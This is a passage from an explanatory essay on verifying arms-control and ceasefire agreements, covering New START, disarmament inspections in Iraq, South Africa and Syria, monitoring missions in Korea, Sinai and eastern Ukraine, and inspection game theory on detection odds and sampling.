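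Nobody could then check Russia's promise from the ground. In its last data exchange, for September 2022, Russia had declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. Analysts can count silos and submarines fairly well from satellite images, but the images don't show what is under a missile's nose cone, so adding a few warheads to existing missiles would have been almost impossible to detect.

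U.S. law required the State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) and earlier reports to certify Russia's compliance or discuss any non-compliance in detail. In its report on 2022, the department said it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the warhead limit all year, but added that this was not a finding that Russia had exceeded the limit. Inspections might have settled the question.

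New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Donald Trump, who wanted China in any new agreement, did not commit. In Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), the American under secretary Thomas DiNanno argued that a treaty with only one other nuclear power no longer made sense. The same article puts each country's deployed strategic warheads at about 1,700. That figure by itself is not evidence of a violation, because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry.

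On the day the treaty expired, the two countries agreed to restore high-level military contacts. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal under which neither side would do anything drastic for six months. Neither arrangement provides a list of missiles to check. When the six months were up, a source told Kommersant that no dialogue on arms control was under way (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

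On 19 November 2026, the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation. Their statement contained no steps towards limits on arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Xi Jinping left out China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it would negotiate, which may be a small opening for negotiations. By the end of November, no agreement had replaced New START's limits, notices or inspections.

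### Iraq destroys weapons without witnesses

In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in Kuwait, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with ranges above 150 kilometres, and to surrender them for supervised destruction. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to carry out inspections. Iraq declared only part of what it had. That summer, its forces secretly destroyed many of the undeclared weapons, and Iraq did not admit this until March 1992.

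Iraq thus did much of what the Security Council wanted, but in a way it could not prove. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 48 missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agent, and there was little dispute about those. Its inspectors had to reconstruct the rest from pits full of scrap, incomplete papers and the accounts of officials who had already lied to them.

UNSCOM's inspectors did best with missiles. Iraq had imported 819 Scud-type missiles from the Soviet Union, and the inspectors could get this number from the supplier. They subtracted the missiles Iraq had fired in its wars, used in tests and training, or destroyed under supervision. Iraq said it had secretly destroyed 85 others. The inspectors dug up the remains, matched engine parts to serial numbers and identified 83 of the 85. Overall, they accounted for 817 of the 819.

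Biological weapons left inspectors far less to dig up. Iraq denied having made biological agents until July 1995, and it admitted putting them in weapons only after Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programmes, defected that August. It then declared that it had made about 8,500 litres of anthrax and destroyed it all in 1991. UNSCOM had evidence that Iraq had imported enough nutrient to grow much more. By testing the soil at a dump site, inspectors could show that anthrax had been poured there, but not how much. They had the same difficulty with the 1.5 tonnes of VX, a nerve agent, that Iraq said it had dumped.

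UNSCOM left in December 1998, and its successor, UNMOVIC, began inspections in November 2002. UNMOVIC excavated a site where Iraq said it had blown up 157 bombs filled with biological agents, and found the remains of most of them. This supported part of Iraq's account of the bombs, but the inspectors still could not establish how much agent Iraq had made. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, told the Security Council in February 2003 about a document that left some 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent unaccounted for. "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist," he said, adding that the possibility could not be excluded.

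The American and British governments treated such gaps as signs of a hidden arsenal, and invaded in March. The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States set up to find the weapons, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and it found no later stockpile. American troops found thousands of chemical munitions from before 1991, so Iraq's accounts had been incomplete. Most of the shells had decayed, however, and the munitions did not amount to a usable arsenal.

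Iraq was partly to blame for others' doubts, because it had concealed weapons, destroyed them in secret and then concealed the destruction. But when inspectors ask for proof that every litre is gone, that proof may no longer exist. If Iraq had invited UNSCOM to watch the destruction in July 1991, it would have had a far better record than anything its officials could write later.

### South Africa's uranium

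South Africa also dismantled its weapons before telling anyone. On 24 March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk announced that the country had built six nuclear devices and taken them apart before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had observed none of this work.

But the agency's inspectors had been working in South Africa since November 1991. When the country came under safeguards, it had to declare all its nuclear material, but not what it had used the material for. South Africa therefore listed the highly enriched uranium from its weapons without mentioning the weapons. The inspectors checked the declared uranium with their own measurements, then turned to the harder question of whether the country had made more than it declared.

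All of South Africa's weapons-grade uranium came from one pilot plant near Pretoria. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent of uranium-235, the form a bomb needs, and the plant separated it into a small enriched stream and a large depleted one. The uranium-235 that went in must therefore equal what came out in both streams, plus whatever remained in the equipment or got lost. If *F* is the weight of uranium fed in, *P* the enriched product and *W* the waste, and each *x* is the fraction of uranium-235, then without losses

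*F* × *x*<sub>F</sub> = *P* × *x*<sub>P</sub> + *W* × *x*<sub>W</sub>

For example, 100 tonnes of natural uranium contain about 700 kilograms of uranium-235. If the waste contains 500 kilograms, the remaining 200 or so must be in the product, the pipes or the losses. A government that declares only 100 kilograms would need to account for the other 100.

The first calculations suggested that the plant could have made more enriched uranium than South Africa had declared. The inspectors went through years of daily operating records, measured the waste and talked to the people who had run the plant. Its performance had varied a good deal, and a chemical accident had shut it down in 1979. After accounting for factors like these, the agency judged that the amount the plant could have produced was consistent with the declaration, within the margin of error that measurements of old waste always leave.

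After de Klerk's announcement, the IAEA added nuclear weapons specialists to the team. South Africa let them visit the former weapons buildings, interview staff and see other places on request. It had destroyed many design documents, but it still had records of the uranium sent to the weapons makers and returned. The team compared these with the dismantling records and with the uranium in storage. It also watched South Africa disable two shafts it had dug for nuclear tests in the Kalahari desert. In September 1993, the agency reported finding no sign that sensitive parts of the weapons programme remained in usable form.

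South Africa's openness helped a great deal, but the physical evidence was also better than in Iraq. South Africa had taken its devices apart and kept the uranium, so the inspectors could weigh the most important ingredient, whereas Iraq had poured its anthrax into the ground. The inspectors could also estimate the original total without relying only on the government's word, much as UNSCOM could use Soviet delivery figures for Iraq's missiles. If South Africa had burned the plant's operating records, its cooperation might not have been enough.

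### What Syria left out

International inspectors checked the destruction of Syria's declared chemical weapons, unlike that of Iraq's and South Africa's secret ones. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a nerve-agent attack killed many people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections under the convention. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*.

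The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that other countries destroyed all the declared chemicals that left Syria in 2014 and that the OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. These findings cover only what Syria declared, and the same report states that Syria's declaration "still cannot be considered as accurate and complete".

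The OPCW had doubted Syria's list since 2014. By October 2024, Syria had amended its declaration 20 times, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR). Some amendments are normal when a country declares a large programme in a hurry, but 20 in eleven years suggest that Syria admitted things mainly when inspectors confronted it. The inspectors recorded 26 outstanding issues and had resolved seven by May 2026. The other 19 involved large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared or that the OPCW had not verified.

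Three chemical attacks in March 2017, well after the declared stockpile had gone, also suggested that Syria had not declared everything. In 2020, the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used in those attacks, but Syria did not do so. In April 2021, the member states punished Bashar al-Assad's government by suspending some of Syria's rights in the organisation, but this did not give inspectors access to any more sites.

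After Assad fell in December 2024, Syria's new authorities invited OPCW inspectors to investigate. Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, but the OPCW had information on more than 100 others. From March 2025 to May 2026, its teams visited more than 20 locations, took 19 samples and interviewed former weapons experts. They judged that Syria might have been required to declare at least four of those locations. Laboratories found two chemical warfare agents in barrels buried at one site.

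Inspectors still faced problems after they gained access. The OPCW reported that 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a location in the Aleppo area, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. In March 2026, the inspectors had to leave Syria for several weeks for security reasons.

In May, they went to several undeclared locations in northern coastal and central Syria and found dozens of chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, as well as thousands of pages of documents. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta in 2013, according to the United Nations' *10164th Meeting (AM)*. The find settled the main question about Assad's declaration by showing that Syria had kept weapons off it. A decade of letters, meetings and amendments had not revealed these weapons.

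The new government corrected the declaration in June, adding a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions. The OPCW's member states restored Syria's rights on 9 July. Reuters' *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* reports that the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that an OPCW team verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August. For those bombs, disarmament had returned to its normal order, in which a state declares its weapons before inspectors witness their destruction. The OPCW had last verified the destruction of chemical munitions in Syria in 2014.

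Syria's foreign minister told Arab News and other reporters that the country had handed over more than 100,000 documents by October. He also warned of mines, damaged sites and records that Assad's officials had hidden or destroyed. In early November, an OPCW team identified more equipment that had probably served to make or use chemical weapons, according to SANA's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية تشيد بتعاون سوريا في تدمير أسلحة*. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, doubts that his country will ever be able to submit a "100-percent accurate declaration", according to the Arms Control Association's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*.

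## What can observers between hostile armies confirm?

Armies that stop fighting often stay close together, and each side fears that the other will use the pause to bring in more soldiers and guns. Many ceasefires and peace treaties therefore limit the forces near the front and ask outside observers to check. In Korea, the checks collapsed within three years of the 1953 armistice. In the Sinai desert, they have continued since 1982. In eastern Ukraine, observers reported breaches for more than seven years, until Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022.

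| | Korea, 1953–57 | Sinai, since 1982 | Eastern Ukraine, 2014–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Check that neither side adds soldiers or weapons | Check limits on forces in four zones | Report on security and, later, the withdrawal of heavy weapons |
| Baseline | None | A ceiling for each zone | Incomplete lists of weapons |
| Access | Ten ports of entry, other places on request | All four zones | The whole area on paper, but often blocked |
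| Composition | Two countries chosen by each side | Troops from over ten countries, American civilian observers | Unarmed civilians from many countries, including Russia |
| Reporting | To a joint commission of the two armies | To the two governments, in private | To all OSCE states and the public |
| Outcome | Inspections ended in 1956, the weapons limit in 1957 | Limits still apply, with agreed exceptions | Withdrawal never completed |

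### Ten ports of entry in Korea

The Korean War stopped on 27 July 1953 with an armistice between the UN Command, the American-led force defending South Korea, and the armies of North Korea and China. The UN Command had wanted the two sides to inspect each other without restriction. The northern side refused and proposed that neutral countries inspect a few agreed places instead, as *Die Schweiz und die NNSC* (Zala, Steiner and Bär, 2023) explains. The UN Command chose Sweden and Switzerland. The northern side chose Poland and Czechoslovakia, both Soviet allies, after the UN Command rejected the Soviet Union.

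The armistice let each side replace soldiers but not add any ("The World and Japan" Database, *Agreement between the Commander-in-Chief, United Nations Command, on the one hand*, 1953). Under paragraph 13(c), each side could bring in up to 35,000 soldiers a month on rotation, but its total arrivals since the armistice could never exceed its total departures. Each side had to report its arrivals and departures every day.

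Paragraph 13(d) applied the same principle to combat aircraft, armoured vehicles, weapons and ammunition. Each side could replace what it had lost, worn out or used up, but only "piece-for-piece of the same effectiveness and the same type". It had to report every incoming shipment and explain what had happened to the old items.

Troops on rotation and replacement weapons could enter only through ten ports of entry, five on each side. These included the harbours of Inchon and Pusan in the South and the railway towns of Sinuiju and Manpo on North Korea's border with China. The four neutral countries formed a supervisory commission, which had an inspection team at each port and ten mobile teams in reserve. Either side could ask for a special inspection wherever it suspected a breach, much like a challenge inspection. Inspectors could examine weapons closely enough to rule out reinforcement but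 could not study secret designs, an early form of managed access.

The armistice had no baseline, because the two sides had to report what came in and went out but not what they already had in Korea. In October 1953, the UN Command asked the commission to look for fighter jets that North Korea had allegedly smuggled to Uiju airfield in containers. *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (Jonsson, 2006) describes how Polish and Czechoslovak members delayed the visit. When the team arrived, it found no containers. The Swiss member asked to see the airfield's flight log to find out whether the fighters had been there since the war, but the base commander refused. The Czechoslovaks proposed reporting that the jets had been there during the war, but the Swedes and Swiss would not agree, so the commission sent no report.

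The date mattered because North Korea had probably brought in many aircraft before the rule existed. According to an intelligence document released by the CIA, about 200 aircraft, including 100 MiG-15 jets, entered in crates before the armistice, and others followed in August. With a list of the aircraft in Korea on 27 July, inspectors could have distinguished those that arrived before the armistice from those that arrived after it.

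### Why the Korean inspections failed

In the North, the teams could check transports only with two hours' notice, and had to rely on the authorities' announcements instead of original documents. At Manpo, they checked about four trains a week, and the cargo always matched the declaration exactly, which would have been better evidence if the inspectors had chosen the trains themselves. At Sinanju, there was no traffic to check. Sven Grafström, who led the Swedish delegation, visited Sinuiju in November 1953 with about 30 people and saw boxes of apples and some scrap metal.

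The South was more open at first, and the teams could watch the UN Command's large troop rotations. But Grafström complained that the Command was careless with its reports on weapons, so even friendly inspectors had trouble making sense of the figures. From April 1954, the teams faced similar restrictions in the South. They could no longer see original documents and had to apply before inspecting a rotation.

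The two sides also used different procedures for reporting combat material, according to a May 1954 letter from the commission summarised by Dodis (1954), Switzerland's research centre for diplomatic documents. The UN Command later counted 162 northern reports on combat material against 1,969 of its own over the same period. That gap alone proves little, since an army that receives fewer shipments has fewer to report. The Command also pointed out that none of the northern reports mentioned aircraft. This is more suspicious, because American intelligence believed the North was flying many.

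The commission could not settle such questions because each side had chosen half of its members. A two-to-two vote produced no finding, and reports by individual inspectors counted only as information. Jonsson cites James Lee, a former adviser to the UN Command, who accused the Polish and Czechoslovak members of regularly vetoing inspections in the North. The Swiss wanted to be impartial, but if they abstained, the Poles and Czechoslovaks outvoted the Swedes. Zala and colleagues describe how the Swiss therefore came to look like advocates for the South.

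Even an honest and united commission would have missed anything that bypassed the ports. Lee claimed there was strong evidence that North Korea had brought in aircraft elsewhere. A 1957 TIME article, openly hostile to the North, reported that North Korea had built railway tracks around the ports to bring in weapons. Grafström thought effective control would need about a hundred inspection sites on each side instead of five.

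By 1956, the inspections had become routine. *Schlussbericht des Chefs der schweizerischen NNSC-Delegation, Minister Real* (Real, 2023), the final report of that year's Swiss delegation head, describes how Polish and Czechoslovak inspectors in the North insisted on examining every announced transport in person. Real suspected that they wanted to make the northern checks look more effective. His first-hand account is hard to reconcile with Zala and colleagues' statement that the North had allowed no port inspections since February 1954.

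Real was more worried about the South. The UN Command had introduced security measures, mainly to prevent incidents between the inspectors and South Koreans, who had demonstrated against the commission. These measures had almost stopped the work in the southern ports. The Command even proposed that inspectors check from a helicopter instead of on the ground.

### The end of the weapons limit

On 31 May 1956, General Robert Gard of the UN Command announced that it was suspending the commission's inspections in the South. He blamed northern violations and obstruction by the commission's Polish and Czechoslovak members, and claimed that his own side had fully cooperated, which Real's account of the southern ports contradicts. Real noted that most accusations against the Poles and Czechoslovaks dated from before autumn 1955, and that the commission lacked the evidence to judge whether the Command's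 reasons were sound. The teams stopped work in the South on 9 June, and the commission withdrew its northern teams over the next few days.

The United States had justified the move to its allies on 4 May by comparing the armistice to a contract, in which one party may suspend its obligations while the other is in default. *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, May 4, 1956* (1956) records that Belgium opposed any unilateral action that seemed to depart from the armistice, and that the Netherlands wanted some kind of control to continue.

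Paragraph 13(d) still applied, but American commanders wanted to replace equipment that was becoming obsolete. The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, June 26, 1956* (1956) records a discussion of how to report new weapons in vaguer terms. The Command might report a new fighter in place of an old one without naming the models, and might count the Honest John, a nuclear-capable rocket, as artillery. By then, the southern ports had no inspectors to compare the report with the cargo.

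Most public estimates of the northern build-up came from the UN Command's side. In June 1956, Papers Past's newspaper article *Arms Inspection In Korea* reported that the North had about 600 aircraft, including 400 jets, and a year later TIME put the number of jets above 500. The North had barely had an air force at the time of the armistice. American officials were less sure in private, and Jonsson reports that they found it difficult to prove northern violations. In his November 1956 *Memorandum From the Director of the Office of Northeast Asian Affairs*, Parsons argued that the United States would need to suspend 13(d) only if the North were staging a sharp build-up and the Command needed far more weapons, "which is not now the case". He added that the Command had not kept proper accounts of its own worn-out equipment.

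On 21 June 1957, the UN Command nevertheless renounced paragraph 13(d) until the military balance was restored and the North showed it was willing to comply. The northern representative, General Jung Kook Rok, accused it of trying to wreck the armistice and "turn South Korea into an American base of atomic warfare", according to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note*. The North said it had brought in no weapons from abroad. The Polish and Czechoslovak delegations had accused the UN Command of violations as early as 1954, though the Swiss and Swedes called these accusations a distortion, as Dodis records. The complaint about nuclear weapons had more substance, since the United States stationed its first ones in South Korea in January 1958.

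North Korea expelled the commission's Czechoslovak delegation in 1993 and its Polish delegation in 1995, but the commission still has five Swiss and five Swedish officers. According to the Swiss Armed Forces (2023), they inspect guard posts, observe exercises in the South and investigate suspected ceasefire violations.

### Force limits in the Sinai

Egypt and Israel fought four major wars between 1948 and 1973. Under their 1979 peace treaty, Israel returned the Sinai peninsula and Egypt accepted limits on its forces there. Israel also accepted limits on its forces in a narrow strip on its side of the border.

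| Zone | Location | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| A | Western Sinai, beside the Suez Canal | 22,000 Egyptian soldiers, 230 tanks, 126 field guns |
| B | Central Sinai | 4,000 Egyptian border troops with light weapons and wheeled vehicles |
| C | Eastern Sinai, beside Israel | Egyptian civil police and international observers, no Egyptian army units |
| D | Strip inside Israel | 4,000 Israeli soldiers, 180 armoured personnel carriers, no tanks or artillery |

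The UN could not provide a monitoring force because the Soviet Union opposed the treaty. Egypt, Israel and the United States therefore created the Multinational Force and Observers (MFO), which began work in April 1982, when Israel completed its withdrawal. Its soldiers patrol and run observation posts in Zone C, and a team of American civilians checks all four zones from vehicles and aircraft. The team must make these checks at least twice a month. It must also carry out any additional check that Egypt or Israel requests within 48 hours, and the other government cannot block the request.

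The tank ban in Zones B and C is easier to check than the ceiling on tanks in Zone A. The three founding governments share most of the costs equally, so the MFO does not depend on one inspected party for its money the way an evaluator hired by an AI developer might.

The treaty allows Egypt and Israel to change the limits by agreement. In 2005, when Israel left the Gaza Strip, it let Egypt station 750 border guards along the Gaza border, in Zone C. After armed groups became stronger in northern Sinai in 2011, Israel accepted much larger Egyptian deployments, including tanks and helicopters. The two governments call such exceptions "agreed activities", and the MFO checks whether the forces comply with the agreed terms. But in August 2012, Israeli officials complained that Egypt had sent in tanks without asking first.

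The exceptions keep the treaty workable, but they make compliance harder for outsiders to judge. A photograph of a tank near the Israeli border used to be evidence of a violation. Now the viewer also has to know whether Israel agreed to the deployment, how large a force it allowed and for how long. The governments do not usually publish these details.

In January 2025, Israel's ambassador in Washington, Yechiel Leiter, accused Egypt of seriously violating the treaty by building bases in the Sinai that were suitable only for attack. In September, Axios reported that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had asked the Trump administration to press Egypt to reduce its forces. Israeli officials claimed that Egypt had extended runways for fighter jets and dug underground facilities that could store missiles, though the officials had no evidence of missiles inside. Egypt's State Information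 Service replied that the troops were there to secure the border against terrorism and smuggling, and that Egypt had coordinated their presence with the other parties to the treaty.

The MFO can check some of these claims better than any newspaper can, because its observers can count tanks, see that a runway is longer, and compare what they find with the agreed terms. But it reports its findings only to Egypt and Israel, so the public has to rely on the two governments' competing statements and can't treat the MFO's silence as evidence for either side. Confidentiality probably helps the governments settle small breaches without embarrassment, but it also lets either one make a public accusation without showing what the observers found.

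### Missing howitzers in eastern Ukraine

The OSCE sent its Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine in March 2014, shortly before Russian-backed forces seized parts of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions. It was a civilian mission, separate from the military inspections under the Vienna Document. After a first ceasefire failed, representatives of Ukraine, Russia, the OSCE and the two separatist areas signed a second agreement in Minsk in February 2015.

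The second agreement required both sides to withdraw heavy weapons by equal distances. Each side had to move guns of 100 millimetres or more back at least 25 kilometres, creating a zone at least 50 kilometres wide. The zone was 70 kilometres wide for most rocket launchers and 140 kilometres for the longest-range rockets and missiles. In September 2015, the sides also agreed to pull tanks, mortars and smaller guns back 15 kilometres.

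Monitoring was harder because the two sides had to measure from different lines. Ukraine had to measure from the actual front, and the separatists from the line of September 2014. The separatists had captured territory since then, and they took the town of Debaltseve within days of the signing. Monitors therefore had to know which side owned a howitzer, as well as where it was, to judge whether it was in the right place.

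The two sides moved many weapons to storage sites, where monitors could count them and record serial numbers. The mission had asked for full inventories, withdrawal routes and storage locations, but received only partial information. Monitors could therefore confirm that the howitzers at a site had left the front, but not that a unit had handed over all its howitzers.

The mission could still compare each site with what it had seen on earlier visits. Its daily reports listed weapons missing from storage and weapons that patrols or drones had seen too close to the front. In 2017, it counted about 4,000 weapons in places where they should not have been, and more than 400,000 ceasefire violations, most of them explosions and bursts of gunfire. The same tank could be counted on several days, and many others must have escaped notice, so the weapons count is not an estimate of how many weapons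 were in breach. It does show that both sides repeatedly broke the agreement.

Armed men often turned patrols back, more frequently in the separatist areas, and guards sometimes kept storage sites locked. Mines closed many roads. In April 2017, an explosion under a patrol vehicle killed Joseph Stone, an American paramedic working with the mission. Monitors rarely patrolled at night because of the danger, so the mission relied on cameras and drones, which soldiers jammed or shot at.

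Weapons could also arrive from Russia across about 400 kilometres of border that Ukraine did not control. A separate OSCE mission watched two Russian checkpoints there, but its observers could not search vehicles, and Russia ended the mission in 2021. In 2018, the monitoring mission's drones filmed convoys of trucks crossing the border at night on a dirt road where there was no official crossing. As at the Korean ports, the observers stood at official entrances, and traffic could enter elsewhere.

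Unlike the MFO, the mission published most of its findings, usually within a day, so anyone could read that a howitzer was missing. It generally did not say which side had violated the ceasefire, although it often gave the direction of fire. Publication gave governments and journalists a common record, but it did not persuade the parties to return the weapons. After invading in February 2022, Russia refused to extend the mission's mandate, which ended on 31 March.

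### Willing parties or better monitoring?

Egypt and Israel may have kept the Sinai limits because both wanted them. Egypt had regained its territory, and Israel had gained peace with its strongest neighbour. American aid gave both governments another reason to preserve the treaty. Cheating was also less useful because a large Egyptian force would have to cross some 200 kilometres of desert between the Suez Canal and the border before it could threaten Israel.

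The MFO also had a better design than the Korean commission. It had numerical limits to check and could visit places other than ports, and no group of member countries could block a finding. But if the quality of monitoring decided the outcome, the Ukraine mission should have achieved more than it did. By 2018, it had several hundred monitors, as well as drones and cameras, and it reported every day. It lacked reliable access, which the parties could have given it at any time.

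An earlier mission in the Sinai also suggests that the parties' wishes matter more. UN peacekeepers had stood between Egypt and Israel since the 1956 war. In May 1967, Egypt told them to leave, and they did. War began less than three weeks later. The comparison is imperfect because that force did not have the MFO's duty to check limits on weapons, but it shows that a monitor can do little once its host wants it gone.

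These explanations are hard to separate because a government that wants limits to last also tends to give observers access. Willingness explains more of the difference between the Sinai and the other two missions, partly because it explains why the MFO could do its job. The monitoring is still useful in itself, because if Israel sees an Egyptian column moving and fears an attack, it can ask for a check within 48 hours instead of mobilising.

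Three cases are too few to show how often such arrangements help. In *Peace Time* (2004), the political scientist Virginia Page Fortna compared the terms of almost fifty ceasefires in wars between states after 1945 with how long each lasted before the same countries went back to war. She also studied the conflicts between India and Pakistan and between Israel and Syria in detail. Peace tended to last longer when the agreement included a demilitarised zone, peacekeepers, a joint commission for disputes or an outside guarantee. She found little evidence that limits on arms made peace last longer.

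Governments choose these terms, however, which could distort the comparison. Observers will appear to work even when they make no difference if countries that already want peace are more willing to accept them, and they will look less useful than they are if they mostly go to the most dangerous ceasefires. Fortna tried to correct for this using factors such as how deadly the war was, whether one side had clearly won, and the countries' history of conflict. The benefit of strong agreements remained, and she found no sign that countries had adopted them mainly in the easy cases. In separate research on civil wars, she found that peacekeepers tended to go to the harder cases and still substantially reduced the risk of another war.

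Researchers can adjust statistically only for what they can measure, and their data do not include a government's private wish for peace. Suzanne Werner and Amy Yuen argued in *Making and Keeping Peace* (2005) that ceasefires were more fragile when outsiders had pressed the armies to stop before the fighting had shown which side was stronger. They doubted that the terms of the agreement did much to change this.

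Fortna measured whether war returned, not whether the parties obeyed limits on their weapons. Korea, which has a demilitarised zone and a joint commission, is a success by that measure because full-scale war has not resumed since 1953. But the inspectors at the ten ports never managed to establish how many weapons either side had brought in.

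## When can a notice be trusted?

Past cases alone cannot show how much checking is enough, because governments have complied with some lightly inspected agreements and broken others that were closely inspected. Game theorists have tried to calculate how much is needed since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned some of the first studies. Their models greatly simplify governments, and most of the numbers below are invented, but the calculations show what trust in a notice depends on.

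### When lying does not pay

Suppose that the government in the earlier example gives notice that all 90 of the brigade's tanks have left the border region, but hides 30 of them in a forest. If nobody finds out, it gains a military advantage worth *g*. If monitors catch it, it ends up worse off by *L* than if it had told the truth. When the probability of getting caught is *p*, the lie is worth on average

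(1 − *p*) × *g* − *p* × *L*

On this scale an honest notice is worth zero, so the lie stops paying once

*p* ≥ *g* / (*g* + *L*)

With a gain of 1 and a loss of 4, the threshold is 20 per cent, and it rises quickly as the loss shrinks.

| Loss if caught, for a gain of 1 | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 19 | 5% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 80% |
| 0 | 100% |

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same threshold. He notes that officials often criticise analysts for assuming that a state might cheat on a treaty it has ratified. He replies that analysts must work out what a state would get by cheating before they can show that it does best by complying.

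A 20 per cent chance of detection may deter a government from lying, but if the government lied anyway, monitors would miss the lie four times out of five. A neighbour who relies on such a system is trusting the government to conclude that lying is not worth the risk and to act on that conclusion.

Inspections can also deter by making a violation more expensive. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (Lippitz and Strait, 1989) gives the example of a country that spreads secret weapons production over a wide area to hide it from satellites. If hiding the 30 tanks costs the government 0.5 whether or not it succeeds, the threshold falls from 20 to 10 per cent.

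### How many sites to inspect

Inspectors can rarely visit every site on a list. Suppose a government declares 100 sites and its entries for five of them are false. Inspectors visit 18, the number of inspections that New START allowed each country in a year, and choose them at random. They miss the lie only if all five false sites are among the 82 they don't visit. The probability of that is

82/100 × 81/99 × 80/98 × 79/97 × 78/96 ≈ 0.36

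They therefore find at least one false site about 64 per cent of the time, assuming that inspectors always recognise a false site when they visit one.

| Sites inspected out of 100 | Chance of finding at least one of five false sites | Chance of finding a single false site |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 18 | 64% | 18% |
| 45 | 95% | 45% |

A single false site is much harder to find, and 18 inspections give slightly less than the 20 per cent chance of detection needed to deter a government with a gain of 1 and a loss of 4. But one false site may also bring a smaller gain. If it brings a fifth of the gain and the penalty stays the same, the threshold drops below 5 per cent and five inspections are enough. In practice the penalty would probably shrink too, since few governments would abandon a treaty over one site.

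Inspectors are more likely to find a violation the longer it lasts. If they draw a new sample of 18 sites every year, they have a 63 per cent chance of finding a single false site within five years, provided that the host leaves it as it is.

A clean result should reassure the neighbour but not remove all doubt. Suppose the neighbour initially thought that an honest list and a list with five false sites were equally likely. After 18 inspections without a problem, it should still put the chance of a false list at about 27 per cent, falling to about 4 per cent after 45.

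This arithmetic covers only the sites on the list, so even 100 visits would not find tanks hidden at an undeclared site. Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, pointed out in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962) that a party may tamper with the whole population from which inspectors draw their sample. A government that expects random visits to its declared sites has a good reason to keep those sites in order and do anything forbidden elsewhere, as Syria did with some of its chemical weapons.

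Inspectors also can't solve the problem by visiting buildings at random. If a country has 10,000 buildings large enough to hide the tanks, 18 random visits have a 0.18 per cent chance of finding the one that holds them. Inspectors need evidence that points to a particular building, such as a satellite image, a delivery record or a defector's account.

### Why some cheating persists

The deterrence threshold is based on a fixed chance of detection, but inspectors also respond to what they expect the other side to do. Avenhaus illustrates this problem using ticket checks on public transport in Munich. Suppose a ticket costs €3, the fine is €60 and each check costs the operator €1.20. If every passenger paid, the checks would waste money, so the operator would stop them, and passengers would then stop paying.

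In theory, the two sides settle where neither can do better by changing its behaviour alone. The operator checks 5 per cent of passengers, so a fare dodger's average fine (5 per cent of €60) equals the fare. Two per cent of passengers travel without a ticket, and the fines from those caught just cover the cost of the checks. Some cheating persists because without it the operator would have no reason to check anyone.

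Munich's treasurer complained in 1997 that the city's fare inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suspects this was partly because habitual fare dodgers had learned to recognise the inspectors before they could start work.

Dresher studied a version of this problem in which an inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods to cover. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) generalises it and works through small cases. The simplest case has two months, one inspection and one possible violation. The host knows whether the inspector has already come, and it gains 1 from a successful violation and loses 1 if caught.

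If an inspector with one visit to make in two months always comes in the same month, the host can safely cheat in the other. Her best plan is to come in the first month with probability one third and otherwise wait for the second. The host's best reply is to cheat in the first month, also with probability one third, and to cheat in the second if she has already used her visit. Out of nine such games, the host on average behaves honestly in four, gets away with a violation in four and gets caught in one.

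In 1966 the mathematician Michael Maschler changed two of Dresher's assumptions. He treated a discovered violation as bad for both sides, because an arms inspector would rather prevent a violation than catch one. He also let the inspector announce her odds of inspecting in advance and commit to them, for example by letting a roulette wheel decide each month whether she inspects.

In the two-month case, the inspector keeps the same one-third odds of visiting in the first month. The host now knows that it gains nothing on average by cheating while she still has a visit left. If she raises the odds slightly, it is strictly better off waiting. It therefore cheats only in the second month, and only if the wheel sent her in the first, because she then has no visit left. The host cheats in one game out of three, compared with five out of nine in Dresher's version.

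All the remaining cheating happens because the host knows the inspector has no visits left. The OSCE had this problem when states used up each other's inspection quotas early in the year. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could set an overall frequency of inspections instead of a fixed number, and use a public random draw to decide when they happen. If the draw sends inspectors to a site in 25 per cent of months and they always recognise a violation, a government facing the 20 per cent threshold never has a month when it is safe to cheat. If they recognise only half the violations, they have to visit in at least 40 per cent of months to meet the threshold.

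Keeping to the announced rate may be hard. After ten years of expensive trips that found no violations, a finance ministry will be tempted to skip a few. Once the host notices, the inspections no longer deter it. A treaty that makes the draw compulsory protects the inspectors from their own side's impatience as well as from the host.

### When most alarms are false

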